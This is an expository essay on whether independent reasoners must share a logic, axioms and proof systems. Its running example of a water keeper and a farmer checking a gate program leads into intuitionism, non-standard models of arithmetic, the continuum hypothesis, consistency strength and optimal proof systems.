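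But the farmer has to decide what to believe. Suppose the farmer knows that an argument's premises are true, and the argument is valid in one correct logic but invalid in another. Stephen Read argues that the farmer should accept the conclusion, because the first logic guarantees that it is true and the second merely fails to guarantee it. The stronger logic then seems to be the one that matters, and pluralism collapses. *Rivalry, Normativity, and the Collapse of Logical Pluralism* (Stei, 2017) extends the objection to a wider class of pluralists.

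One solution is to let the subject determine the logic. An intuitionist can use excluded middle for anything that a finite check would settle, and a relevant logician can accept that everything follows from a contradiction in subjects where there is no danger of one arising. The keeper and the farmer could both reason classically about a fixed number of gates over a single season, whatever they think about infinity.

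W.V. Quine, an American philosopher, thought that science could decide between logics. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he wrote that no statement is immune to revision, and he saw no difference in principle between giving up excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics and replacing Ptolemy's astronomy with Kepler's. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, separate the claim that only experience confirms logical laws from the claim that experience can give us reason to revise them. If Quine was right, rational agents who studied the same universe independently might reach the same logic for the same reason they reached the same physics.

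Hilary Putnam offered an example in 1968, when he compared distribution to Euclid's geometry, which physicists had given up as a description of space because of general relativity. He argued that if we give up distribution, we can say that a particle has definite properties even when nobody measures them. On his view, the electron is up along the horizontal and either up or down along the vertical, and the paradoxes come from distributing "and" over "or".

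Most philosophers rejected the argument, and Putnam later did too. *Distribution can be Dropped* (2024) quotes his 2012 admission that he had been "wrong to think that a tenable realistic interpretation must give up classical logic." There are other ways to make sense of quantum mechanics, and physicists do the calculations with classical mathematics.

Distribution is also hard to give up, because we can prove it by considering cases. Suppose that A holds and so does "B or C". If B holds, then "A and B" holds, and if C holds, then "A and C" holds. Either way, "(A and B) or (A and C)" holds. To reject this proof, a quantum logician has to say that we can't keep assuming A when we consider the case of B. In quantum logic, "B or C" can be true when neither B nor C is, so "or" may have changed its meaning.

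The question isn't entirely closed, because Drozdowska (2024), in *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, accepts much of the criticism of Putnam but still argues that empirical facts can bear on which laws of logic are adequate. Even so, Putnam himself eventually abandoned his attempt to derive a new logic from physics, which is the best-known attempt of this kind.

### What the farmer can still accept

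Disagreement about logic matters less to the keeper and the farmer than one might expect. Intuitionistic arithmetic, or Heyting arithmetic (HA), has the same axioms as PA and differs only in its logic. In the early 1930s Gödel and Gentzen independently found a translation from PA to HA. It leaves equations, "and", "if", "not" and "every" as they are and makes two changes:

- "A or B" becomes "not (not A and not B)".
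- "There is an x with property F" becomes "not every x lacks F".

Nothing has changed for the keeper, because the old and new versions are equivalent in classical logic. The new versions are weaker for the farmer, because they only rule something out. For example, excluded middle, "P or not P", becomes "not (not P and not not P)". The farmer can prove this, because "not P" and "not not P" contradict each other and so can't both hold. The proof works even if P is "there are infinitely many twin primes", because it doesn't need to settle whether P is true.

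The other axioms and rules also carry over to HA. For example, each case of induction translates into another case of induction. A machine can therefore turn any proof in PA into a proof of the translated statement in HA. So the farmer's caution gives no extra protection against inconsistency, because a contradiction in PA would become a contradiction in HA.

The translation changes what some statements mean to the farmer. If the keeper proves that there is a safe schedule, the farmer receives a proof that not every schedule is unsafe. But for many claims about programs, the farmer can recover a proof of the original statement. PA and HA prove the same statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", if we can check R for any two numbers by calculation. "This program halts on every input" has that form, with x as the input and y as the number of steps. The result also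 covers the claim that the gate program never opens both gates at once, since we can check any one step by calculation.

Harvey Friedman found an elegant proof of the result in 1978. Let H be the statement that the program halts on some input. The translated proof ends with "not not H". For an intuitionist "not A" means "A implies a contradiction", so the last line means "if H implies a contradiction, then there is a contradiction". The proof uses only one rule specific to contradictions, which is that everything follows from one. We can therefore replace the contradiction with H throughout, adding "or H" to each equation so that the rule still works. The last line then amounts to "if H implies H, then H". Since H implies H, the program halts.

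More complicated statements remain in dispute. Suppose the keeper's program releases a whole number of units of water each year, sometimes lowering that number but never raising it. The release can't fall below zero, so the keeper proves that there is a year after which it never changes. This claim has a different form, because no calculation can check that a given year is the last one with a cut.

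The farmer can't always prove the same thing. Suppose the program releases one unit a year while it searches for a contradiction in HA, and cuts the release to zero if it finds one. If HA proved that there is a year after which the release is never cut, the proof would yield a particular year. The farmer could run the search up to that year, find no contradiction (assuming HA is consistent), and conclude within HA that none will ever appear. HA would then prove Con(HA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

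The keeper and the farmer will always agree on how much water the program releases in a given year. But the keeper's proof doesn't give the date when the cuts will end, which the farmer might want to know.

This agreement does not fully extend beyond arithmetic or to other logics. In Brouwer's theory of the real numbers, every function defined on all of them is continuous. A classical mathematician would offer as a counterexample the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Brouwer would deny that it is defined everywhere, because we can't always tell whether a number is negative. This part of the dispute involves axioms as well as logic. Relevant logicians may also have to give up some arithmetic. Friedman and Robert Meyer showed in 1992 that a well-known relevant version of PA cannot prove a theorem of PA about the remainders of square numbers.

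### Can a reasoner take up a new rule?

The farmer might agree to use the keeper's logic for the sake of a deal. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests that some rules, such as modus ponens, can't be adopted this way. Modus ponens lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Suppose the tortoise accepts that the upper gate is open, and that if the upper gate is open, the lower gate is shut, but doesn't conclude that the lower gate is shut. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, that if the first two are true, the lower gate is shut. The tortoise agrees, adds this as a third premise, and still doesn't conclude anything. Adding more premises won't help, because the tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to a conclusion.

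In 1936, Quine used this regress to argue against the idea that logic rests on conventions. Conventions are general, so we need logic to apply them to particular cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1974 lecture, published as *The Question of Logic* (2024), that the same difficulty arises for Quine's own view that logical laws are hypotheses.

Kripke, quoted in Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), imagines a man who doesn't see that a general statement implies its instances. The man believes that all ravens are black, but can't infer that a raven locked in a dark room is black. Kripke tells him that every general statement implies each of its instances. The man believes this too, but it is itself a general statement, so he can't apply it to the one about ravens.

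Romina Padró developed the argument and named it the "adoption problem". In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* she describes adopting a rule as starting to infer in accordance with it because one has accepted it. Someone who already infers that way has nothing to adopt, and if the rule is among the most basic, accepting it won't help anyone else start to do so.

The argument covers fewer rules than it may seem to. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine someone who can't infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". We can tell them that if a particular thing has a property, then something has that property. They can then substitute the paper and its colour into this pattern and infer the conclusion by modus ponens. A reasoner who can already substitute into patterns and use modus ponens can adopt many other rules. The farmer could adopt excluded middle in the same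 way, by accepting "P or not P" as a pattern and substituting the statement about twin primes for P. The keeper could do the reverse and stop using excluded middle.

Even the basic rules might be learnable by other means. In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) distinguish knowing that a rule is correct from knowing how to use it, and training can provide the second kind of knowledge. In *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Williamson describes a child who has picked up the patterns n/n = 1 and 0/n = 0. The child applies both to 0/0, gets 1 = 0, and learns to restrict them. Williamson also recalls that some of his contemporaries at Oxford seemed to have taken up intuitionistic logic, and he didn't doubt them when they said they had.

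The adoption problem suggests that strangers who can explain rules to each other must each be able to apply a general statement to a particular case (universal instantiation) and draw the conclusion (modus ponens). Suki Finn argues on similar grounds that even pluralists need both rules when they reason about logics. Some logicians deny that modus ponens is always valid, because of paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is false", but they can still rely on it when no such sentences are involved.

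Boghossian and Wright distinguish being guided by a rule from merely conforming to it. Someone guided by the rule for castling in chess might check its conditions one by one and infer that the move is allowed. A proof checker only has to conform to modus ponens, so it can apply the rule without having any beliefs about it. This may not solve the tortoise's problem, because the tortoise could own a proof checker and still not accept the conclusion.

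Suppose the checker accepts a proof that the lower gate is shut. The tortoise sees this and believes that whatever the checker accepts is true. To conclude that the gate is shut, it has to apply that general belief to this case and then use modus ponens. A second machine that printed "therefore the gate is shut" would only give the tortoise another printout to reason about.

Someone could wire the checker to a seed drill so that planting starts when the checker accepts the proof. Nobody then needs to infer anything from the result, but whoever wired the machines together has already decided what follows from it.

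The farmer already knows how to use both rules, so the checker is more useful there. It replaces thousands of steps with two. It can also check proofs in a logic that the farmer rejects. If a classical checker accepts a PA proof that the gate program always halts, the farmer can believe that the program always halts, because HA proves it too.

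## Must rational agents accept the same axioms?

Suppose the keeper and the farmer both use classical logic and accept every axiom of PA. They could still mean different things by "number", because the axioms are true of more than one number system.

### Numbers beyond all the numbers

To see this, we can add a symbol c to the language of PA, along with infinitely many new axioms: c is larger than 0, c is larger than 1, c is larger than 2 and so on. The enlarged theory is consistent. A proof has finitely many lines, so a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms. If the largest number in them were 1,000, we could read c as 1,001, and every axiom in the proof would be true of the ordinary numbers, so the axioms couldn't imply a contradiction.

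Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects of which all its axioms are true. PA therefore has a model that contains something larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such a model non-standard. In it, c has a successor, c + 1, and a predecessor, c − 1, which is also larger than every ordinary number. According to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013), there are as many countable non-standard models as there are real numbers. (A model is countable if we can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on.)

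Induction doesn't rule c out, because PA's induction axioms cover only the properties that we can define with PA's own symbols, and being ordinary isn't one of them. If it were, induction would prove that every number is ordinary, since 0 is ordinary and the number after any ordinary number is ordinary too.

Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in PA and opens both gates if it finds one. PA doesn't prove its own consistency, so it has a model in which the search succeeds, at a step that is not an ordinary number. If the farmer's numbers were like the numbers in this model, the farmer and the keeper could accept the same axioms while the farmer wrongly believed that the gates would open one day and the keeper denied it.

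This can't happen with anything PA proves, because PA's theorems are true in all its models and every model begins with the ordinary numbers. If PA proves that the gate program never opens both gates, the program doesn't open both at any ordinary step, whatever else the farmer counts as a number.

The keeper and the farmer also need to agree on what a proof is, and a proof has to be finite. A farmer whose numbers included c might count a string with c lines as a proof. This is awkward for arithmetical pluralism, which Picollo and Waxman describe in *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax* as the view that there are many apparently conflicting arithmetics, each true in its own language. A pluralist who accepts both the keeper's and the farmer's numbers also seems to need two notions of proof.

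### Nobody can add non-standard numbers

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved a theorem that seems to settle which numbers the farmer means. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2023) states that the ordinary numbers are the only countable model of PA with computable operations. No program can compute addition in a countable non-standard model.

The proof uses a task that no program can do. Some programs stop and print "yes", some stop and print "no", and others do neither. Suppose a sorting program could put every program into one of two groups, with all those that print "yes" in group A and all those that print "no" in group B. We could then write a new program that runs the sorter on the new program's own code and prints "no" if the answer is A and "yes" if it is B. The sorter would have put the new program in the wrong group.

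In a non-standard model, a single number encodes such a sorting. For any k, we can multiply together some of the first k primes, including the nth prime exactly when the nth program prints "yes" within k steps. PA proves that this product exists for every k, so the non-standard model contains such a product, d, for k = c. Since c exceeds every ordinary number, d covers all ordinary programs, however long they take to stop.

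If we could compute addition in this model, we could test whether 5, for example, divides d by searching for a number q and a remainder r below 5 such that q + q + q + q + q + r = d. The search would always end, because PA proves that such q and r exist. We could do the same for every ordinary prime and so build the impossible sorter. Addition in the model is therefore not computable.

So if the farmer can add any two of their numbers, those numbers must be the ordinary ones. The difficulty is that a computation has to end after finitely many steps. *Searching through the reals* (2015) similarly points out that "computable" in Tennenbaum's theorem means computable in terms of the ordinary numbers. A keeper who isn't sure what the farmer means by "number" can't be sure what the farmer means by "computable" either. The keeper can't find out by watching the farmer add, because the keeper will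 only ever see sums of ordinary numbers.

The theorem also depends on which operations we take as basic. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, describes a theory that Fedor Pakhomov constructed in 2022. It is PA with different basic symbols, in the sense that each theory can define the other's symbols and prove its theorems, yet it has a computable non-standard model. Independent reasoners might start from symbols like Pakhomov's. But addition as defined in his model still isn't computable, so his result offers no way to do the farmer's accounts with non-standard numbers.

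### Matching two sets of numbers

The philosopher Charles Parsons proposed another way for two speakers to check that their numbers match. Richard Dedekind had proved in 1888 that any two systems with a first number, a successor operation and induction have the same structure, but his induction applied to every set of numbers. Parsons wanted to avoid sets because the idea of number seems more elementary. He treated induction as an open-ended rule that covers any property a speaker comes to understand, including properties described in someone else's vocabulary.

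The keeper can match the two sets of numbers as follows:

- The keeper's 0 matches the farmer's 0.
- If x matches y, the number after x matches the number after y.

Each of the keeper's numbers has a match by the keeper's induction, since 0 has one and, if a number has one, so does the next. Each of the farmer's numbers has a match by the farmer's induction. Further inductions show that no number has two matches and that sums match sums. If the farmer had an extra number c beyond all of the keeper's, then "matches one of the keeper's numbers" would be true of 0 and pass from each number to the next, but be false of c. The farmer would have to give up either c or induction for that property.

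This would be enough for agreement, since any statement of arithmetic would then be true of both systems or of neither. It doesn't show that the numbers are the ordinary ones, because two non-standard systems could match each other.

The philosopher Hartry Field objected that an open-ended rule of induction amounts to a statement about all properties. Tim Button and Sean Walsh make a similar objection and conclude that we understand the rule no better than we understand "all properties". If the keeper doubts that the farmer means the same thing by "number", the keeper can equally doubt that the farmer means the same thing by "any property".

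Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, try to do without the open-ended rule by letting each speaker use induction only for properties that the two vocabularies can express. They find that this is not enough, since the ordinary numbers and a non-standard system can together satisfy all the axioms. This is possible because no formula in the combined vocabulary expresses "x matches y".

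Väänänen's *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020) repairs the proof by assuming that both speakers are talking about the same objects, though perhaps with different operations on them. Another repair uses a third copy of PA whose numbers include both speakers' numbers and can encode lists of matching pairs. Maddy and Väänänen object that the keeper has no grounds for assuming common objects, and that the third copy of PA does not represent the keeper's own point of view. They conclude that Parsons has not yet succeeded.

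The third copy may be less of a problem for agents who exchange messages, because they already need a theory of strings of symbols and could treat both sets of numerals as strings. They would still have to trust induction on strings.

It isn't clear that even humans all accept induction. Maddy and Väänänen describe experiments in which Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez showed college students a picture proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The picture starts with one dot, adds three to make a 2 × 2 square, then five to make a 3 × 3 square, and so on. The researchers focused on students who understood the claim and expected it to hold for the next few numbers, and asked them whether it might fail for some large number. Only a third of those with mathematical training, and fewer than 10% of the others, were sure it couldn't. Nearly 40% of the untrained students found a large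 counterexample plausible, including one who remarked that "it's too hard to draw a million dots".

Maddy and Väänänen treat these results as preliminary, and some of the students may have doubted the picture more than the claim. But the results fit the gap between counting and induction that Minsky's search left open.

### The continuum hypothesis

The disagreement about sets is more serious. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than counting numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no set of real numbers has a size between these two.

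If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes CH. Gödel showed in the 1930s that every model of ZFC contains a model, made up of sets that can be defined in stages, in which CH is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method for enlarging a model with new sets, and used it to add so many real numbers that CH becomes false. Anything ZFC proves is true in all of its models, so it can't prove CH or its negation. The usual stronger axioms about infinite sets don't settle CH either.

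Most independence results leave open whether the statement is true, but the logician Joel David Hamkins thinks the question is settled for the continuum hypothesis (CH). In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), he argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that CH is true in some universes and false in others. According to *Formalism 25* (2025), he compares CH to a switch because set theorists can turn it on and off by forcing. In his view, knowing how the switch works answers the question of whether CH is true.

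Hamkins also doubts that a new axiom could ever settle CH. Set theorists have worked in universes where CH is true and in universes where it is false, and found nothing wrong with either. If an axiom implied that CH is false, they would reject it as a general truth about sets, because they already know universes in which CH is true. He compares this to offering someone who has been to Manhattan a principle implying that only Brooklyn exists.

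### A different history of the calculus

In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) imagines a history in which mathematicians came to adopt the continuum hypothesis (CH) as an axiom. If he is right, whether mathematicians adopt CH could depend on their history.

Newton and Leibniz based the calculus on infinitesimals, which were supposed to be smaller than every positive number without being zero. George Berkeley mocked them as "the ghosts of departed quantities", and in the nineteenth century mathematicians replaced them with limits. Hamkins imagines a history in which Newton and Leibniz were a little clearer. In it, they say that infinitesimals belong to a second, larger realm of numbers, now called the hyperreals. Leibniz adds that hyperreals fill every gap between numbers, such as the gap between 0 and the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on,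 and Newton adds that both realms obey the same laws. Abraham Robinson turned these ideas into a rigorous theory in the 1960s.

In this history, the hyperreals become as familiar as fractions. Around 1900, mathematicians look for properties that uniquely identify each of their number systems, as they did in our history. ZFC is enough for the real numbers, because it proves that the different ways of constructing them all produce the same structure.

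ZFC does not settle whether there is only one system of hyperreals. Hamkins's imaginary mathematicians want a system that obeys the algebraic laws of the real numbers, fills every gap that a sequence of numbers can describe, and is as small as possible. CH implies that exactly one such system exists, apart from differences in notation. Alan Dow showed in 1984 that if CH is false, there is more than one. CH is therefore equivalent to the claim that "the hyperreals" refers to a single structure. Mathematicians who had relied on that structure for two centuries would have a good reason to make CH an axiom.

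When they later discovered forcing, they would regard universes where CH fails as pathological. Our mathematicians feel similarly about set theory without the axiom of choice, where the fractions can have two different algebraic closures (the systems we get by adding solutions to all polynomial equations).

Hamkins acknowledges a 1977 result by Jean Esterle, who showed that one of these systems fits inside all the others and that we can pick it out without CH. The imaginary mathematicians could therefore have chosen that one and not needed the new axiom. Hamkins replies that when CH is false there are other natural candidates, and it isn't obvious which of them should count as the hyperreals.

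This is the strongest version of the claim that axioms depend on culture, because nobody in the story makes a mistake. The imaginary mathematicians use only theorems that ours accept, but they discover them in a different order. The two communities could still understand each other. Ours would accept the theorem "if CH, then the hyperreals are unique", and theirs would accept the proof that CH is independent of ZFC. Both also have the same counting numbers, fractions and real numbers, since the story changes nothing more basic than the hyperreals.

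### The case for a single universe

Hamkins admits that anyone who believes in a single universe of sets will see his story differently. If CH is either true or false, an argument that it could have been a fundamental truth is an argument that it is true.

There are good reasons to believe in a single universe of sets. We can specify a set of counting numbers by answering yes or no for each number, and it is natural to think that there is a definite collection of all such sets. CH is a question about sizes within that collection, so it should have an answer even if we can't find it. Forcing doesn't show otherwise, because someone who believes in one universe can regard Cohen's models as structures inside it, just as someone who believes that space is flat can study the surface of a sphere.

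A theorem Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930 seems to support this view. If the axioms of set theory apply to all properties whatsoever, any two universes agree as far up as they both go. CH concerns sets that appear early on, so it would be true in all such universes or in none. Button and Walsh conclude from a later version of the theorem that it isn't obvious how anyone can regard CH as indeterminate. But "all properties" raises the same problem here as it did for Parsons, because a pluralist will reply that what counts as all properties differs from one universe to another.

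Belief in a single universe also gives set theorists a reason to keep looking for axioms. W. Hugh Woodin first argued that CH is false and later that it is true, as his theories developed. Scientists also change their minds about questions that have answers, so his reversal need not mean that nothing settles the question.

*Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) calls Hamkins's view the most coherent form of pluralism about sets, but notes that it rests on controversial claims. One of his principles, listed in *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020), is that every universe has non-standard numbers from the perspective of some other universe. If so, no universe has the ordinary numbers in an absolute sense, and the disagreement extends from sets to arithmetic. But one can be a pluralist about CH without accepting this principle, because changing whether CH holds doesn't change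 the numbers.

### What the disagreement leaves alone

Suppose the keeper accepts CH and uses it to prove that the gate program never opens both gates. The farmer rejects CH but can still accept the conclusion.

The reason is that any model of ZFC contains Gödel's smaller model, in which CH is true, and the two have the same counting numbers with the same addition and multiplication. The keeper's conclusion is true in the smaller model, and because it is only about counting numbers, it is also true in the larger one. It is therefore true in every model of ZFC, so by Gödel's 1929 theorem, ZFC proves it without CH.

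The same reasoning applies to anything the farmer proves by assuming that CH is false. Cohen's method adds sets of counting numbers without adding any counting numbers. So ZFC proves the same statements of arithmetic whether we add CH, its denial or neither. The keeper and the farmer could therefore disagree about CH and still agree about what every program does.

Other axioms do affect which statements of arithmetic we can prove. An inaccessible cardinal is a size so large that the sets built up below it form a model of ZFC. If we add the axiom that one exists, we can prove Con(ZFC), a statement of arithmetic that ZFC alone can't prove if ZFC is consistent. This is one of many large cardinal axioms.

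Agents with different axioms could contradict each other about arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. A reasoner who adopted that axiom would expect a search for a contradiction in PA to eventually find one, and however long the search ran, it could never prove the reasoner wrong.

But a mistake of this kind can go in only one direction. Suppose a consistent theory that includes PA proves that a program never opens both gates. If the program did open both at some step, we could run it to that step and turn the record into a proof in PA that both gates opened, and the theory would contradict itself. So the farmer can trust the keeper's proof of safety as long as the keeper's theory is consistent, even if some of its axioms are false. A proof that the gates will eventually open is less reliable, since a consistent theory can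 prove that a program will open them when it never does.

### Do stronger theories agree?

Agents who wanted to go beyond ZFC would have to choose between large cardinal axioms, but so far these choices have mostly not led in different directions. Logicians rank theories by consistency strength. A theory S is no stronger than T if a fixed base theory, such as PA, proves that if T is consistent, then S is too. Some pairs of theories are incomparable, because neither consistency claim follows from the other in the base theory. But the theories that mathematicians have proposed for their own reasons can nearly always be ranked against each other.

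This is surprising because the ideas behind them are so different. In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, Hamkins (2022) mentions measurable cardinals, which come from measure theory, and Ramsey cardinals, which generalise ideas about colouring graphs. Friedman has called the phenomenon one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics.

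*Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory* (Jeon and Walsh, 2023) reports the set theorist John Steel's observation that natural theories extending ZFC fall in the same order whether ranked by strength or by arithmetical theorems. The stronger theory proves every statement of arithmetic that the weaker one proves, and usually more. Steel sees this as a sign that there may be "one road upward" to mathematical truth. If he is right, agents who independently looked for stronger axioms would differ about arithmetic only in how much of it they could prove.

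Nobody has defined "natural" precisely, and Hamkins thinks the word hides exceptions. One of his examples is a cautious way to list the axioms of ZFC. We write them down one at a time, but stop if we ever find a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. He argues that this is natural because it is what we would actually do. If no such proof exists, the cautious list contains every axiom of ZFC. But the claim that the list is consistent is weaker than the claim that ZFC is consistent, because if the list stopped, it would be finite, and ZFC proves that any finite part of its axioms is consistent. Hamkins also varies the stopping condition to get lists with incomparable consistency strengths.

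These examples are compatible with agreement about arithmetic, because agents who used different cautious lists would have the same axioms and theorems. The lists differ only in what follows from the claim that each is consistent.

Another of his examples is aimed at Steel. Let T be ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, and let U be ZFC with Con(T). U is stronger than T, since it proves that T is consistent. But for every statement A of arithmetic, T proves "if ZFC proves A, then A is true", and U does not prove all of these. Steel answers that U isn't natural, because it assumes that large cardinals are consistent without assuming that they exist. Hamkins points out that set theorists often assume exactly that in published theorems. Still, T and U don't contradict each other about arithmetic (if T with Con(T) is consistent), so even this example gives the agents no arithmetical statement to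 disagree about.

His most damaging objection is that set theorists' main methods for comparing theories could never have revealed an exception to the pattern. These methods are forcing and looking for smaller models inside larger ones. Neither changes the arithmetic of a model, but showing that two theories are incomparable requires models with different arithmetic. Mathematicians also designed many large cardinal axioms as stronger versions of earlier ones, so it is unsurprising that they line up, and some important comparisons remain unsolved. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) likewise allows that the pattern may be an illusion due to a lack of examples.

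Hamkins challenges his opponents to replace "natural" with a precise condition and prove that the theories that meet it are linearly ordered by consistency strength. Jeon and Walsh make some progress by proving that large classes of theories are linearly ordered by related measures of strength, and *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (2026) proves this for consistency strength itself, though only for a restricted class. So far, Steel's single road is a pattern in the theories that humans have studied.

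### How little is enough

Most mathematics needs only axioms far weaker than ZFC, and no large cardinals. In the 1970s Friedman started reverse mathematics, a programme to find exactly which axioms a theorem requires. Its practitioners derive the theorem from an axiom, and then the axiom from the theorem, using only a weak base theory. If both derivations work, no weaker axiom would have been enough.

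One example is the theorem that an increasing sequence of real numbers that never exceeds some bound, such as 2, gets closer and closer to a particular number. Suppose we run all programs side by side and keep a total, starting at 0 and adding 1/2ⁿ whenever program n stops. The total keeps growing but never exceeds 2, so by the theorem it approaches some number s. Anyone who knew s precisely enough could tell which programs stop. To find out about program 10, they would wait until the total was within 1/2¹⁰ of s. If program 10 had not stopped by then, it never would, because stopping would push the total above s. The theorem therefore implies that the set of all programs that stop exists, and the base theory cannot prove that it does.

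The theorem is equivalent to the main axiom of the system ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to PA. ACA₀ is enough for most of calculus and much of algebra, but *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) notes that it is conservative over PA, meaning it proves no statement about whole numbers that PA can't prove. A keeper who used calculus to predict the water level could therefore convince a farmer who accepted only PA of any resulting conclusion about whole numbers.

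A weaker system, WKL₀, can prove that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Friedman showed that if WKL₀ proves that a program halts on every input, then primitive recursive arithmetic, the theory that Tait equates with Hilbert's finitary reasoning, proves it too. Maddy and Väänänen report that Stephen Simpson and Keita Yokoyama showed that WKL₀ can also prove Dedekind's theorem that any two systems satisfying his axioms for the natural numbers have the same structure.

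Reverse mathematics covers only objects that we can encode as sets of counting numbers, so it leaves out questions like CH. Stronger theories can also have much shorter proofs of the same theorems. And a few theorems about finite objects can't be proved in PA. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found one about colouring finite sets, which implies that a certain program halts on every input. A farmer who accepted only PA could prove that the program halts on any particular input, but not that it halts on every input.

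## Can one proof system or algorithm be the best?

A farmer who must check a proof before the season ends cannot use one with 10³⁰ lines, even if every line is correct. One could therefore call a proof system best if its shortest proof of any theorem is never much longer than the shortest proof in any other system.

### Any new axiom shortens some proofs

In 1936 Gödel announced that a suitably stronger theory can shorten some proofs by more than any computable amount. If we pick a computable function in advance, such as 2ⁿ, some theorem of the weaker theory has a proof of n symbols in the stronger theory but no proof of 2ⁿ symbols or fewer in the weaker one. If n is 100, any proof in the weaker theory has more than 10³⁰ symbols.

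Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives a proof by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski that adding almost any new axiom to a theory shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can limit. Let T be a theory that contains some arithmetic, and let A be a statement that T doesn't prove. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a very short proof for every statement B, because A implies it. Suppose some computable function limited how much longer the proofs in T could be. A program could then decide whether T proves "A or B" by calculating the limit and checking every string up to that length. But T proves "A or B" exactly when T with "not A" added proves B, and no program can decide what a consistent theory with arithmetic proves, so no such function exists.

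This argument works even if A is false. Adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent to PA makes the proofs of some of PA's theorems much shorter, so shorter proofs are not evidence that an axiom is true. The theorems in the argument are also dull, since anyone who believes A has no use for "A or B".

A more interesting example is the statement that T cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. This follows at once from Con(T). T can also prove it for each n, but Pudlák shows that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T. Since we can write some enormous numbers briefly, the proof from Con(T) might fit on a page when the shortest proof in T has more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

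Theories can differ this much even if they prove the same theorems in the language they share. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZFC with classes, which are collections that may be too big to be sets, but it proves nothing new about sets. Let N be a tower of n twos, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. For n = 5, N has 19,729 digits. GB can prove that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with N symbols or fewer, and the length of the GB proof grows no faster than n². Any ZFC proof of the same statement has length at least a fixed power of N.

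So whatever theory the keeper and the farmer adopt, some extension of it shortens some proofs by more than any computable bound. Pudlák calls such results "rather disturbing" for anyone who wants to explain why a problem is hard. Even if someone showed that a famous conjecture had no proof of manageable length in ZFC, adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom might allow a short one.

### Is there a best way to prove tautologies?

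The question is harder when extra axioms can't add any theorems. A tautology is a formula that is true on every row of its truth table, such as "p or not p". If the gate program has a fixed amount of memory, we can use a tautology to express the claim that it never opens both gates in its first thousand steps. The formula has a variable for each bit of memory at each step. We could check the claim with a truth table, but a table for 100 variables has about 10³⁰ rows.

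Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined proof systems for tautologies very broadly in 1979. Any checking procedure counts if it accepts proofs of all tautologies and nothing else, and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of its input. Even ZFC gives such a system, because we can count a ZFC proof that a formula is a tautology as a proof of the formula. One system simulates another if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer. For example, if the polynomial is n², a tautology with a 1,000-symbol proof in the second system has a proof of at most a million symbols in the first. An optimal proof system simulates every other.

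Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*, asked whether an optimal propositional proof system exists. They proved that one exists if and only if some true theory T, with finitely many axioms, has short proofs that other theories have no short proofs of a contradiction. For every consistent theory S with finitely many axioms, there must be a polynomial p such that, for every n, T proves "S has no proof of a contradiction of n symbols or fewer" in at most p(n) symbols.

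Such a T would be enough. Suppose the keeper has a proof in S that a formula is a tautology, and the farmer accepts only T. As with a false proof of safety, the farmer can show in T that if the formula were false, S would contain a short contradiction. T also has a short proof that S contains no contradiction of that length, so the farmer gets a proof of the formula in T that is at most polynomially longer than the keeper's.

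Krajíček and Pudlák remarked that a theory like T would realise Hilbert's programme in a modified form, though they conjectured that no such theory exists. But they also showed that an optimal system exists if NE = coNE. This equation means that whenever we can verify a question's "yes" answers in exponential time, given the right hint, we can verify its "no" answers in the same way. Johannes Köbler, Jochen Messner and Jacobo Torán later showed that the corresponding equation for doubly exponential time is enough.

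*The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) confirms that the question is still open and helps explain why. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step, and many proofs in complexity theory remain valid if we give every machine the same oracle. In 2025, Egidy and Christian Glaßer constructed an oracle with which no optimal proof system for tautologies exists, and Egidy has now constructed one with which such systems do exist. A proof that works with every oracle therefore can't settle the question either way. No one has ruled out that an ordinary textbook system is already optimal.

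Some harder sets of statements have no best proof system. Messner proved this in 1999 for every set at least as hard as all the problems in coNE. Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, adds that for these sets a program can take any proof system and produce another that the first doesn't simulate, much as we can strengthen any theory T by adding Con(T). Nobody knows whether such a program exists for tautologies.

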